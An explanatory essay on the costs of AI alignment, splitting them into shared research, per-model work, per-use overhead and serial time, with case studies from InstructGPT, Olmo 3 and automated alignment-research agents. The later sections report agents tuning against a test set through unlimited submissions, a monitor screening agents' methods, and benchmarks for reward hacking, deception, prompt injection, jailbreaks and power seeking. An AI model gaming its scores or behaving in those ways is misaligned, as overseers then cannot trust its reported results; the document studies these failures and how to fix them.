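# Fixed research costs and per-model overhead in AI alignment

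## Three kinds of cost: shared research, work on each model, and time

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers intend and pursue the goals they intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines the term similarly and adds that current work tends to concentrate on behaviour. Developers need alignment work because pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, does not produce an assistant. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting model may be highly capable, but it has not been trained to help anyone. Further training, on example answers and on human judgements of the model's own answers, makes it follow instructions and decline dangerous requests.

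The cost of this extra work is usually called the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost of an aligned AI system over an equally capable unaligned one. Some authors call it the "safety tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Besides money, the tax includes developer time, extra computing power and lost performance, according to the entry on LessWrong, an online forum with a long record of alignment discussion. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, nothing is lost by aligning a system, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment removes all of the system's usefulness, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the entry, reality is likely to fall somewhere in between.

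Technical papers often use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a model's score on a general test suite before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a model that falls from 80 points to 77 has a tax of three points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests a method that adds synthetic texts to the pretraining data, counts the difficulty of implementing a technique as well as the loss of general capability. Both measures are useful for comparing techniques on a given model, but they don't show whether a developer will face the same cost again with the next model. Over several generations of models, that can matter more than the size of the initial cost.

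### Four terms and a formula

The costs of alignment come in four forms:

- Fixed research cost is the cost of discovering a method, paid once however many models then use it. A baker may spend months perfecting a recipe, and after that any bakery can follow it.
- Per-model overhead is a cost that returns with each new model, such as training data, compute and testing. A car maker crash-tests every new design, although engineers worked out the test long ago.
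- Per-use overhead is a cost that returns each time a model runs, such as the compute for a second program that monitors it. A driver pays a bridge toll at every crossing.
- Serial time is calendar time taken by steps that must follow one another. A builder can hire more masons, but the concrete still has to cure before anyone builds on it.

The first three are sums of money, and one developer's bill for them is

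C = F/n + M·v + Q·u

F is the fixed research cost, and n is the number of parties who share it equally. M is the number of models the developer builds, v is the alignment cost of each model, Q is the number of times people use those models, and u is the extra cost of each use. The sum does not include serial time, T.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a method costs $90 million to discover and three developers split that cost equally. One of them builds four models, spends $5 million aligning each, and serves 5 billion requests at an extra fifth of a cent per request. That developer pays $30 million for research, $20 million for work on its models and $10 million for use, for a total of $60 million. If it had paid for all the research itself, the total would have been $120 million. If it shares the research cost but builds twelve models instead of four, and the rest stays the same, the total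 is $100 million.

If use instead grows to 50 billion requests, the research and model costs stay the same, but the cost of use rises to $100 million, two thirds of the $150 million total. The average cost per request still falls, from 1.2 cents to 0.3 cents, because the research and model costs are spread over ten times as many requests. It can't fall below 0.2 cents, because each request adds that amount at any scale. A large fixed cost can therefore add little to the cost of each request in a widely used system.

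### Why research can be shared

In the formula, only F is divided, because ideas are what economists call nonrival. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, as with an hour of a computing cluster's or a human rater's time. A training method is nonrival because a second developer can use it without leaving less for the first.

*Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the economist's Nobel-winning work, illustrates the point with oral rehydration therapy. Millions of children in poor countries used to die of dehydration from diarrhoea. The remedy is water with sugar, salt and a few cheap minerals in the right proportions. Once someone had found the proportions, the formula could save any number of children without being used up, but each child still needed a dose.

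In Jones's more formal version, a firm can double its output of an antibiotic by building a second laboratory identical to the first. It must pay for a second set of chemists, ingredients and equipment, but it does not have to invent the antibiotic again. Romer makes the same point in terms of cost, writing that the first unit of a nonrival input is expensive to produce and every later unit costs nothing. In alignment, F corresponds to the instructions for making the antibiotic, and v and u correspond to the second set of chemists and equipment.

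Using a rival's published method is not entirely free, because a developer still needs engineers to make it work in its own training code. In the formula, that expense has to go under v.

Ideas do not always spread, even when they could. Jones notes that patents may restrict the use of ideas, and that people sometimes forget ideas and have to reinvent them, as happened with Roman concrete. AI developers can also choose to keep a method secret, in which case n equals one and every rival that wants the method pays F in full. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that competitors often have good reason to share. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety information and standards, and it describes certain safety advances as offering "minimal competitive edge". In its executive summary, Casper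 and Mindermann, two of the agenda's lead writers, make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be wide, because the training that makes a model safer often also makes it more pleasant to use, and a firm may regard such training as part of its product.

The equal split is also a simplification, because a laboratory that does the research alone and publishes it pays all of F.

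F is a one-time cost only if the method transfers, meaning it works on another model without anyone developing it again. If the old method fails on each new generation of models, researchers have to find a new one each time. The money still goes to research, and rivals can still share the results, but the cost recurs with every generation, much as per-model overhead does.

### Why time does not fit in the sum

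Some work is parallelizable, meaning that many researchers or machines can do parts of it at once. For example, 300 people can check 30,000 transcripts of a model's conversations far sooner than 30 people can. Other work has to be done in order. Researchers cannot analyse an experiment before it has run, or design the follow-up before they have analysed the results.

Suppose a research project contains 300 person-months of perfectly divisible work and eight months of steps that must be done one after another. Thirty researchers would finish in 18 months, ten for the divisible work and eight for the sequential steps. Three hundred researchers would finish in nine months, because the divisible work would take only one. Ten times the staff halves the calendar time, and hiring more people can't reduce it below eight months. The wage bill for the divisible work is the same in both cases, so a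 planner can infer almost nothing about the completion date from the money cost.

Real projects rarely divide so cleanly, and a manager can often buy some speed at a rising price. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call this effect "time compression diseconomies". The mechanism is general, since each additional dollar achieves less when time is fixed. They illustrate it with a British lord who tells an American visitor that a lawn like his needs soil, seed, watering and mowing, all of which money can supply, and five centuries of upkeep. A more practical example is research and development, where a steady rate of spending adds more to a firm's know-how than twice the rate for half as long. The studies they cite for this date from 1967 and 1968, so those studies don't show how large the effect is in AI research.

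T can't be added to the dollar costs because there is no single exchange rate between months and dollars. A firm can estimate the sales it would lose from a month's delay, but absorbing that loss doesn't make the delay any shorter. The loss also depends on what competitors do in the meantime, so the same eight months may cost one developer almost nothing and ruin another.

Serial time, like money, can be spent once or on every model. The eight months in the example are spent discovering a method, and a developer that adopts the published result skips them. If each finished model then needs two months of tests before release, testing four models built in succession takes eight months in total, and each later model adds two more.

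### Two earlier classifications

Two alignment researchers have published widely used lists that divide the costs differently from these four terms. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, describes three taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

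Leike proposes converting the performance tax into a per-use overhead, expressed in money, by measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs each time it runs to regain the lost performance. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the additional answers, as in the first case, would give 30%. The method works only for losses that more computing can repair. A model that refuses a legitimate request may refuse it on every attempt, and the method does not measure that loss.

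The development tax is the least uniform of the three because it contains both F and v. Leike's list includes building a codebase for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A team can reuse most of that code on its next model. The list also includes hiring and managing the people who give the ratings, which a team must largely do again. Leike also suggests counting the whole alignment research community's effort as part of the development tax on future human-level AI, and notes that the search for a solution that worked at every scale would be a one-time cost.

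The difference between per-model overhead and fixed research cost matters in Leike's own argument about automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research. In one scenario, the cost is per-model overhead because each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of new alignment work. If that work would otherwise cost 1% of a generation's development budget, but the tax on the AI systems doing it means they need 1,000% more computing, it costs 11% of the budget every generation. In the other scenario, the work leads once to a solution that scales indefinitely. This makes it a fixed research cost, and all that matters is whether humanity can pay the total before it is too late. Leike calls both costs a development tax.

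In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three ways an aligned system can compete with unaligned ones. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more "to build and/or operate", and date-competitive if developers can create it as soon as its rivals or not much later. The phrase "and/or" combines building and operating costs, which the formula separates. In a comment on a repost of this AI Impacts article, one reader argued, without giving figures, that developers can bear high building costs more easily than high running costs. Kokotajlo, also without giving figures, expected the costs of creating a system to matter far more for control of the future than the costs of operating it.

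Kokotajlo's scenarios also show why the importance of a few months' delay depends on how AI develops. In one, a single AI project improves its system so fast that it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A rival system that is twice as capable at half the price loses because it arrives 100 days later. In another, AI gradually takes over the economy across several decades, and a system's arrival date hardly matters.

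| Term | Leike | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed research cost (F/n) | Development tax, one-time part | Cost of building |
| Per-model overhead (M·v) | Development tax, repeated part | Cost of building |
| Per-use overhead (Q·u) | Performance tax, where extra computing makes up the loss | Cost of operating; performance |
| Serial time (T) | Time-to-deployment tax, in part | Date |

The match in the last row is loose. Leike's tax starts from a finished pretrained model, so it excludes any years of research needed beforehand, and it includes delays that a larger team could have avoided. Kokotajlo's date covers everything up to the system's creation, whatever caused the delay.

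Sorting a method's costs therefore requires answering three questions beyond which tax its developers report. What does somebody pay for only once, and can other developers and later models use the result? What must a developer pay for again, and does that amount grow with the number of models or the number of uses? Which steps would take just as long with ten times the budget?

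## InstructGPT: what the first pipeline cost and what repeating it cost

In 2022 OpenAI published the first well-documented case of aligning a large language model with human feedback that gave enough detail to separate fixed research costs from per-model costs. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often failed to do what people asked. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more writing assignments of the same kind, whereas InstructGPT, the version trained with human feedback, wrote the story.

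Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. On average, the contractors also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

### Seven steps, in order

Leike, one of the project's two leaders, lists seven sequential steps in the pipeline in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The first was collecting prompts, the requests people type into a model. Customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction, so about 40 contractors wrote the earliest prompts. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on their work, put the model online and collected customers' prompts.

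The contractors wrote good answers, known as demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking makes good use of a contractor's time because one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer.

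The next step, reinforcement learning, needed no new human labels. InstructGPT generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, many of them repeatedly, and training pushed it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Finally, contractors compared the finished models' answers with those of GPT-3 and other baselines.

| Step | Paid once | Paid for each model | Has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
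| Prompts | Collecting them | Little, unless people use the new model differently | An early model online, for customers' prompts |
| Demonstrations | Writing them | Little | Prompts |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training code | Compute, search for settings | Demonstrations |
| Comparisons | Interface, instructions, some of the rankings | Rankings of the new model's answers | A model that can write the answers |
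| Reward model | Training it, if several models can share it | A new one if the comparisons change | Comparisons |
| Reinforcement learning | Training code, some settings | Compute, search for settings | Reward model |
| Human evaluation | Interface and instructions | Contractors' ratings | The finished model |

InstructGPT adds almost no overhead per use. It has the same architecture and size as the GPT-3 model it came from, so each word of an answer costs the same to produce.

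OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues trained a single reward model, with 6 billion parameters, and used it for all three. They had to repeat other work for each size. In supervised fine-tuning alone, they tried seven learning rates on each of the two smaller models and five on the largest. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model. Because all three sizes belonged to one family, the shared reward model is only weak evidence that the next generation could reuse the same work.

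The comparisons are the hardest item to classify as a fixed or per-model cost. A stored ranking costs nothing to reuse, but it ranks answers written by a particular model. Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can keep collecting comparisons on its current best model and train a new reward model from them. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised models, which had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

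### Compute, labour and months

Training InstructGPT took little compute compared with pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measure compute in petaflop/s-days, each the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 (0.13% of pretraining) and reinforcement learning took 60 (1.6%). Together, the two runs used about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. That total excludes the reward model and any failed experiments.

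OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) likewise reports that the fine-tuning used under 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute, along with about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Divided evenly among 40 contractors, that is 500 hours each, or about twelve weeks of full-time work. In principle, 400 people could have finished in little more than a week. The team kept the group small because researchers wanted close contact with people doing the task full-time and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

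Leike's "pretty rough" guess is that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. That is much higher than the 2% for compute alone because it covers the whole development tax, which includes people's work. If the guess is anywhere near right, most of the money went on people.

That would explain Leike's claim that most of the cost did not depend on the size of the model. He writes that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3 cost $20 million to develop and InstructGPT $2 million, or 10%. The same $2 million would be 1% of the cost of a $200 million model and 100% of the cost of a $2 million one. A percentage from 2022 therefore doesn't apply to today's far more expensive models. Leike adds that spending probably rises with size in practice, because a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment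 team. The method itself does not require this increase.

A cost that doesn't depend on model size can still recur with each model. Human evaluation, for example, may take as many hours for a small model as for a large one, but a developer has to pay for it each time. Leike's figures on calendar time are better evidence of which work OpenAI had to do only once. The pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time he wrote, the team could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

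On those figures, about two thirds of the original time went into things that later models could share. The remaining three months are an upper limit on the serial time, since a larger team might have shortened some steps. Leike gives no equivalent dollar figure, so the split between fixed research cost and per-model overhead in money is unknown. The first project may also have had to meet a higher standard than "pretty good".

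Leike warns against assuming the saving will continue. He argues that the same techniques will at some point fail to align more capable models, and a faster version of the old training loop will not shorten the work on those models. The reason, which OpenAI gave in 2022, is that human feedback works only if people can accurately judge what the model has done. A contractor can rank summaries of a news article but may not be able to find every flaw in a large codebase. Developers would then need AI systems to help with the judging, and they would have to pay the fixed cost F again. Leike described the infrastructure for this as unfinished.

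### Lost abilities and the price of recovering them

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some tasks that GPT-3 had done well. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax and reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training text into the reinforcement learning. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
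|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The recovery looks less complete when the prompt contains no examples. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.5, reinforcement learning cut this to 13.1, and the mixture raised it only to 15.2. On SQuADv2, the three scores were 64.3, 43.7 and 59.9.

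The remedy works by changing what the training rewards. In simplified form, the model learns to raise the average of

score = r − β·log(p/p₀) + γ·log(q)

Here r is the reward model's rating of an answer, p is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and p₀ is the probability that the supervised model gives it. The β term therefore penalises answers that have become much more likely than they were before reinforcement learning. In the last term, q is the probability that the model in training assigns to a passage of ordinary pretraining text. When γ is above zero, training also rewards the model for continuing to predict such text well.

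The team first had to find out which term would restore the lost scores. Raising β on the smallest model did not, even at 100 times its usual value. Raising γ to 20 or more did, and a single value, 27.8, worked at all three model sizes. Finding this out was a fixed research cost, and anyone who reads the paper can use 27.8 as a starting point.

The remedy takes extra compute each time it is used. The team processed eight pretraining examples for every answer in reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. If compute rose in proportion, about half of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to protecting old abilities, which is somewhat under 1% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Preliminary tests with 32 examples per answer gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long, so the team settled for eight. With this modest per-model overhead, OpenAI avoided most of a performance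 loss that users would have met in every session.

### The same stages in 2025 and 2026

Few developers now publish costs in this detail. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It released Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, together with the training data and code. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, much as InstructGPT did, while Olmo 3 Think first writes out a long chain of reasoning.

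Both go through three stages of post-training, the training done after the base model is complete. The first is supervised fine-tuning, as in InstructGPT. The second, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. A team with OpenAI's 2022 code and rankings could probably have reused parts of the first stage but would have had to rebuild most of the rest.

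*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with about 47 days for the base model and about nine for post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the team tested four learning rates side by side in 36 hours instead of one after another, which would have taken six days. But reinforcement learning could not start until the earlier stages were finished, and its final runs took about five days.

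The 56 days exclude the research behind the method. The team had worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then quickly applied it to the larger one, but it still ran each post-training stage several times. Ettinger and colleagues explain that theory cannot yet predict the best settings for a given base model, so they had to find them by experiment. Until the theory improves, those experiments are per-model overhead.

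*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that base training of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.1 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor occupied for one hour). Post-training added about 25,000 for Instruct, or 2.3% of base training, and about 115,000 for Think, or 10.4%. Both totals include an early supervised stage that the two versions share. Instruct, the version most like InstructGPT, took a share similar to InstructGPT's 1.8%, though the comparison is loose because processors in reinforcement learning spend much of their time waiting. Most of the increase over InstructGPT's share came with long reasoning. Generating practice answers used 87% of the energy in the stages specific to Think.

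The 10.4% is at most a ceiling on what went to alignment after base training in the final Think run. Ettinger and colleagues built post-training datasets that cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, and a single reinforcement learning run can draw on all of them. Following instructions was central to what OpenAI meant by alignment in 2022, but solving competition mathematics was not, and the accounts don't separate the two. InstructGPT's 1.8% has a milder form of the same problem, because its contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so that share also went toward making the product more useful.

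The share of GPU-hours spent on reinforcement learning alone is an even poorer guide to how much a team cares about alignment. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes further training for Indian languages, reinforcement learning took 763 of about 53,000 recorded GPU-hours, or 1.4%. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it took 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for all the other training stages combined. That is 84% of the total, a share about sixty times as large.

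Based on totals from Morrison and colleagues, post-training took 21% of all GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family, and about 92% of that went to tests, failed runs and other development rather than final runs. The team also used 4.9 million hours on a different, less powerful type of processor to generate synthetic training data, which produced about the same carbon emissions as all the final training runs together. Other developers can download that data, so generating it resembles fixed research. Searches for settings that suit one base model have to be repeated for other models, but the published totals do not separate this work from fixed research.

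One pipeline does have a separate stage for values. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen, a family of models with downloadable weights. Before teaching the larger model law and tax, the team corrected its slant on contested political topics by editing its weights and then training it on answers that followed a written constitution. The model's score for handling these topics rose by roughly 75 points out of 100, and its general ability changed by no more than a point. But it scored 78.8 on a separate set of adversarial safety tests, against 95.9 for the original Qwen. After all the later training, the finished Thomson model scored 93.4. The safety of the final model therefore depended partly on training that had other purposes, even though the pipeline had a dedicated stage for values.

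Chen and colleagues put the final training run of the larger Thomson model at under $450,000 and total development at about $40 million, most of it for reusable research, infrastructure and experiments. Those sums cover the whole model, not just alignment, but they suggest that a second run could be far cheaper if the recipe carried over unchanged. One important part, the data mixture for a stage of preference training, did not carry over. The team searched for the best mixture on a small model, but on the large model the winner would have done worse than a mixture the researchers had chosen by hand, so they had to continue the search at full size.

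## Automated alignment researchers: whether a fix found once works on other models

Because Thomson's data mixture did not transfer, the search for it became per-model overhead instead of a fixed research cost.

Whether a fix works on other models matters more when the fix is expensive to find. Suppose a developer builds ten models. If finding a fix costs $3 million, one that works on all ten saves $27 million by avoiding nine more searches. If finding it costs $20,000, the saving is $180,000, which is small for a company that spends millions aligning each model.

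In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published two studies relevant to both transfer and cost. In each, AI agents proposed training methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. The researchers then tried some of the agents' methods on other tasks and models.

### Nine agents on one problem

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model (the teacher) labels examples and a stronger model (the student) has to learn from those labels. The teacher stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both were Qwen models, the teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and the student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat answers people preferred. The teacher often errs,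 so a student that copies it faithfully learns its errors too.

The score, called performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 70%, and the ceiling is 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same problem. Each agent had its own workspace and could post findings to a shared forum, copy other agents' code and send predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best PGR was 0.97. Model calls and training compute cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

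The agents may not have been cheaper than human researchers. In its August study, Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, before computing costs. For a similar sum, the agents worked about seven times as many hours and scored far higher. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, who were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

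The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit as many times as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this let the agents tune against the test set. Results on tasks the agents had never worked on are a better guide.

Adding agents speeds up research less when they all try the same approaches. In the study's main run, each of the nine agents began with a different vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing the weight given to different training examples. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the study, reports that this score was still almost triple the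 human baseline.

Detailed instructions also did harm. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, the agents rushed into full experiments on untested ideas. When the agents could choose their own steps, they tended to run a small test first.

### Two transfer tests with different results

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods for judging chat answers and applied them to mathematics and coding, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could retune settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was about half the method's score on chat but double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

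These tests changed the task but kept the same two models. Changing the model is a better test of whether a research cost is fixed or recurs with each model. Wen and colleagues tried this once, applying one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

Accounts differ on which method the trial used. Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a press report, repeats this. The technical post identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. If the technical post is right, the trial did not test the best method.

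The 0.78 method measures how strongly the untrained student prefers one of two answers, uses this to estimate which of the teacher's labels are likely to be wrong, and corrects them. On the Sonnet 4 data, the preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured them badly, since they tried only a forced choice between the letters A and B.

The trial shows how a method can depend on a property of the model it came from without anyone noticing, though one idea tried in one way is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. A method's failure can also depend on the model. Approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the 4-billion-parameter student, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on a more capable one. A search on small models may therefore discard ideas that could work on large ones.

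### Ten failures and larger models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested transfer more widely. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is reading).

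Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent wrote a short description of a training method and the code for it. A monitoring model then checked that the method did not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. Across all ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

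A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of one gap and 40% of the other would score 60%, but it would score zero if it closed none of the second gap. This made it hard for an agent to score well by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

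The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The researchers then tried a leading method for each failure on a larger model. Sizes in the table are in billions of parameters.

| Failure | Model used in the search | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | Qwen, 2 | 96% | Qwen, 4 |
| Deception | Gemma, 2 | 82% | Gemma, 9 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen, 2 | 79% | Qwen, 4 |
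| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | Phi, 3.8 | 67% | Olmo, 7 |
| Social bias | Olmo, 7 | 60% | Phi, 14 |
| Privacy violation | Phi, 3.8 | 57% | Phi, 14 |
| Power seeking | Llama, 3 | 41% | Phi, 14 |
| Hallucination | Llama, 3 | 40% | Llama, 8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo, 7 | 39% | Phi, 14 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen, 2 | 26% | Qwen, 4 |

The researchers also tested each failure on a benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten benchmarks, training with the agents' top-scoring method improved on the untrained model's score, and the gains held on the larger models. A further test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a conversation designed to draw out bad behaviour and another rates the result. Models trained with the agents' methods were rated safer for almost every failure and conversation length.

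This is much better evidence of transfer than the single trial on Sonnet 4. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different family, so the methods did not depend entirely on the characteristics of one developer's models. But the range of sizes was limited, and the biggest jump was a factor of 4.7, from 3 billion parameters to 14 billion. Every model in the table is small compared with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, so the result is weak evidence about whether the methods would transfer from today's best models to superhuman ones.

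Each method was a program that built a dataset and trained a model on it, and this program is what transferred between models. In 74% of the methods, the program used text that the target model had written. A developer that adopts one of these methods skips the search but still has the per-model overhead of generating the data, running the training and testing the result.

All ten reported methods also lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the safeguard against lost ability because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A later version of the paper, retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, changed the claim that the methods preserve general capability to "largely preserving" it.

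### Four dollars an hour

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 proposals from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per proposal. The team then implemented each proposal and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to pull ahead. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing a score and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which favours lucky ones. According to Anthropic's August announcement, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. The agents' lead over the single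 best human proposal was only 20%, according to the same announcement. Chen and colleagues see the results as a case for dividing the work, with humans choosing the tests, agents searching for promising methods and humans refining what the agents find. They don't treat the results as a direct comparison between humans and agents.

An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The $4 covers only the calls to Claude, not the GPU that trained the target model. At that rate, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one human proposal that took all eight hours. At the April rate of $22 an hour, which includes training compute, the same run would cost about $5,300, and runs for all ten failures would cost about $53,000.

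A developer building twelve models at $5 million of alignment cost each would spend $60 million. Repeating the ten searches for every model would add about $630,000, or roughly 1%, so whether the methods transferred would make little difference to the total cost.

Those figures come from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Chen and colleagues also ran searches on two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and scored ten failures together in each search, using a slightly different list. Each search used twelve agents with eight GPUs each for a week. That is up to 16,128 GPU-hours per model, compared with at most 2,400 for ten separate searches on small models. That maximum is about two thirds of what the Allen Institute used for all of Olmo 3 Instruct's post-training. Repeating a search on a large model therefore takes a noticeable amount of compute. Some of the search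 time was unnecessary, because the winning method for the 72-billion-parameter model appeared 80 hours before the search ended.

### A search on a frontier model

In the August study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had gone through some initial training on alignment-related examples but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to Opus's 158 on an index of general capability compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

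Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method, so that each attempt would be quick. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, while the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. That solution used about 2,400 training examples. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used about 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers in its alignment stage, and Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons.

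Sonnet 5 searched directly on the model it was meant to fix, so the result supports the idea that developers have the resources to search again for each model. It is not evidence that a method found on a small model works on a large one.

Anthropic's announcement calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that figure needs qualification. The production training has to prepare the model for far more than ten measured failures. The 2,400 examples are only the winning dataset and exclude the search, in which each of the 50-odd attempts required training and auditing a frontier-scale model. The 65% comes from the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a real gap in the evidence because Thomson's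 safety score changed by more than ten points during its later training.

Another result suggests that cheap automated search also works outside safety research. *Athanor* (2026) describes how four agents post-trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model in 104 hours. They raised its average on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the 66.5 of the developer's own instruction-following version. On a second set of tasks withheld from the agents, the two models again scored about the same. The report concludes that agents could do this for anyone who has the computing resources and "can score the behavior they want automatically".

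### What the scores miss

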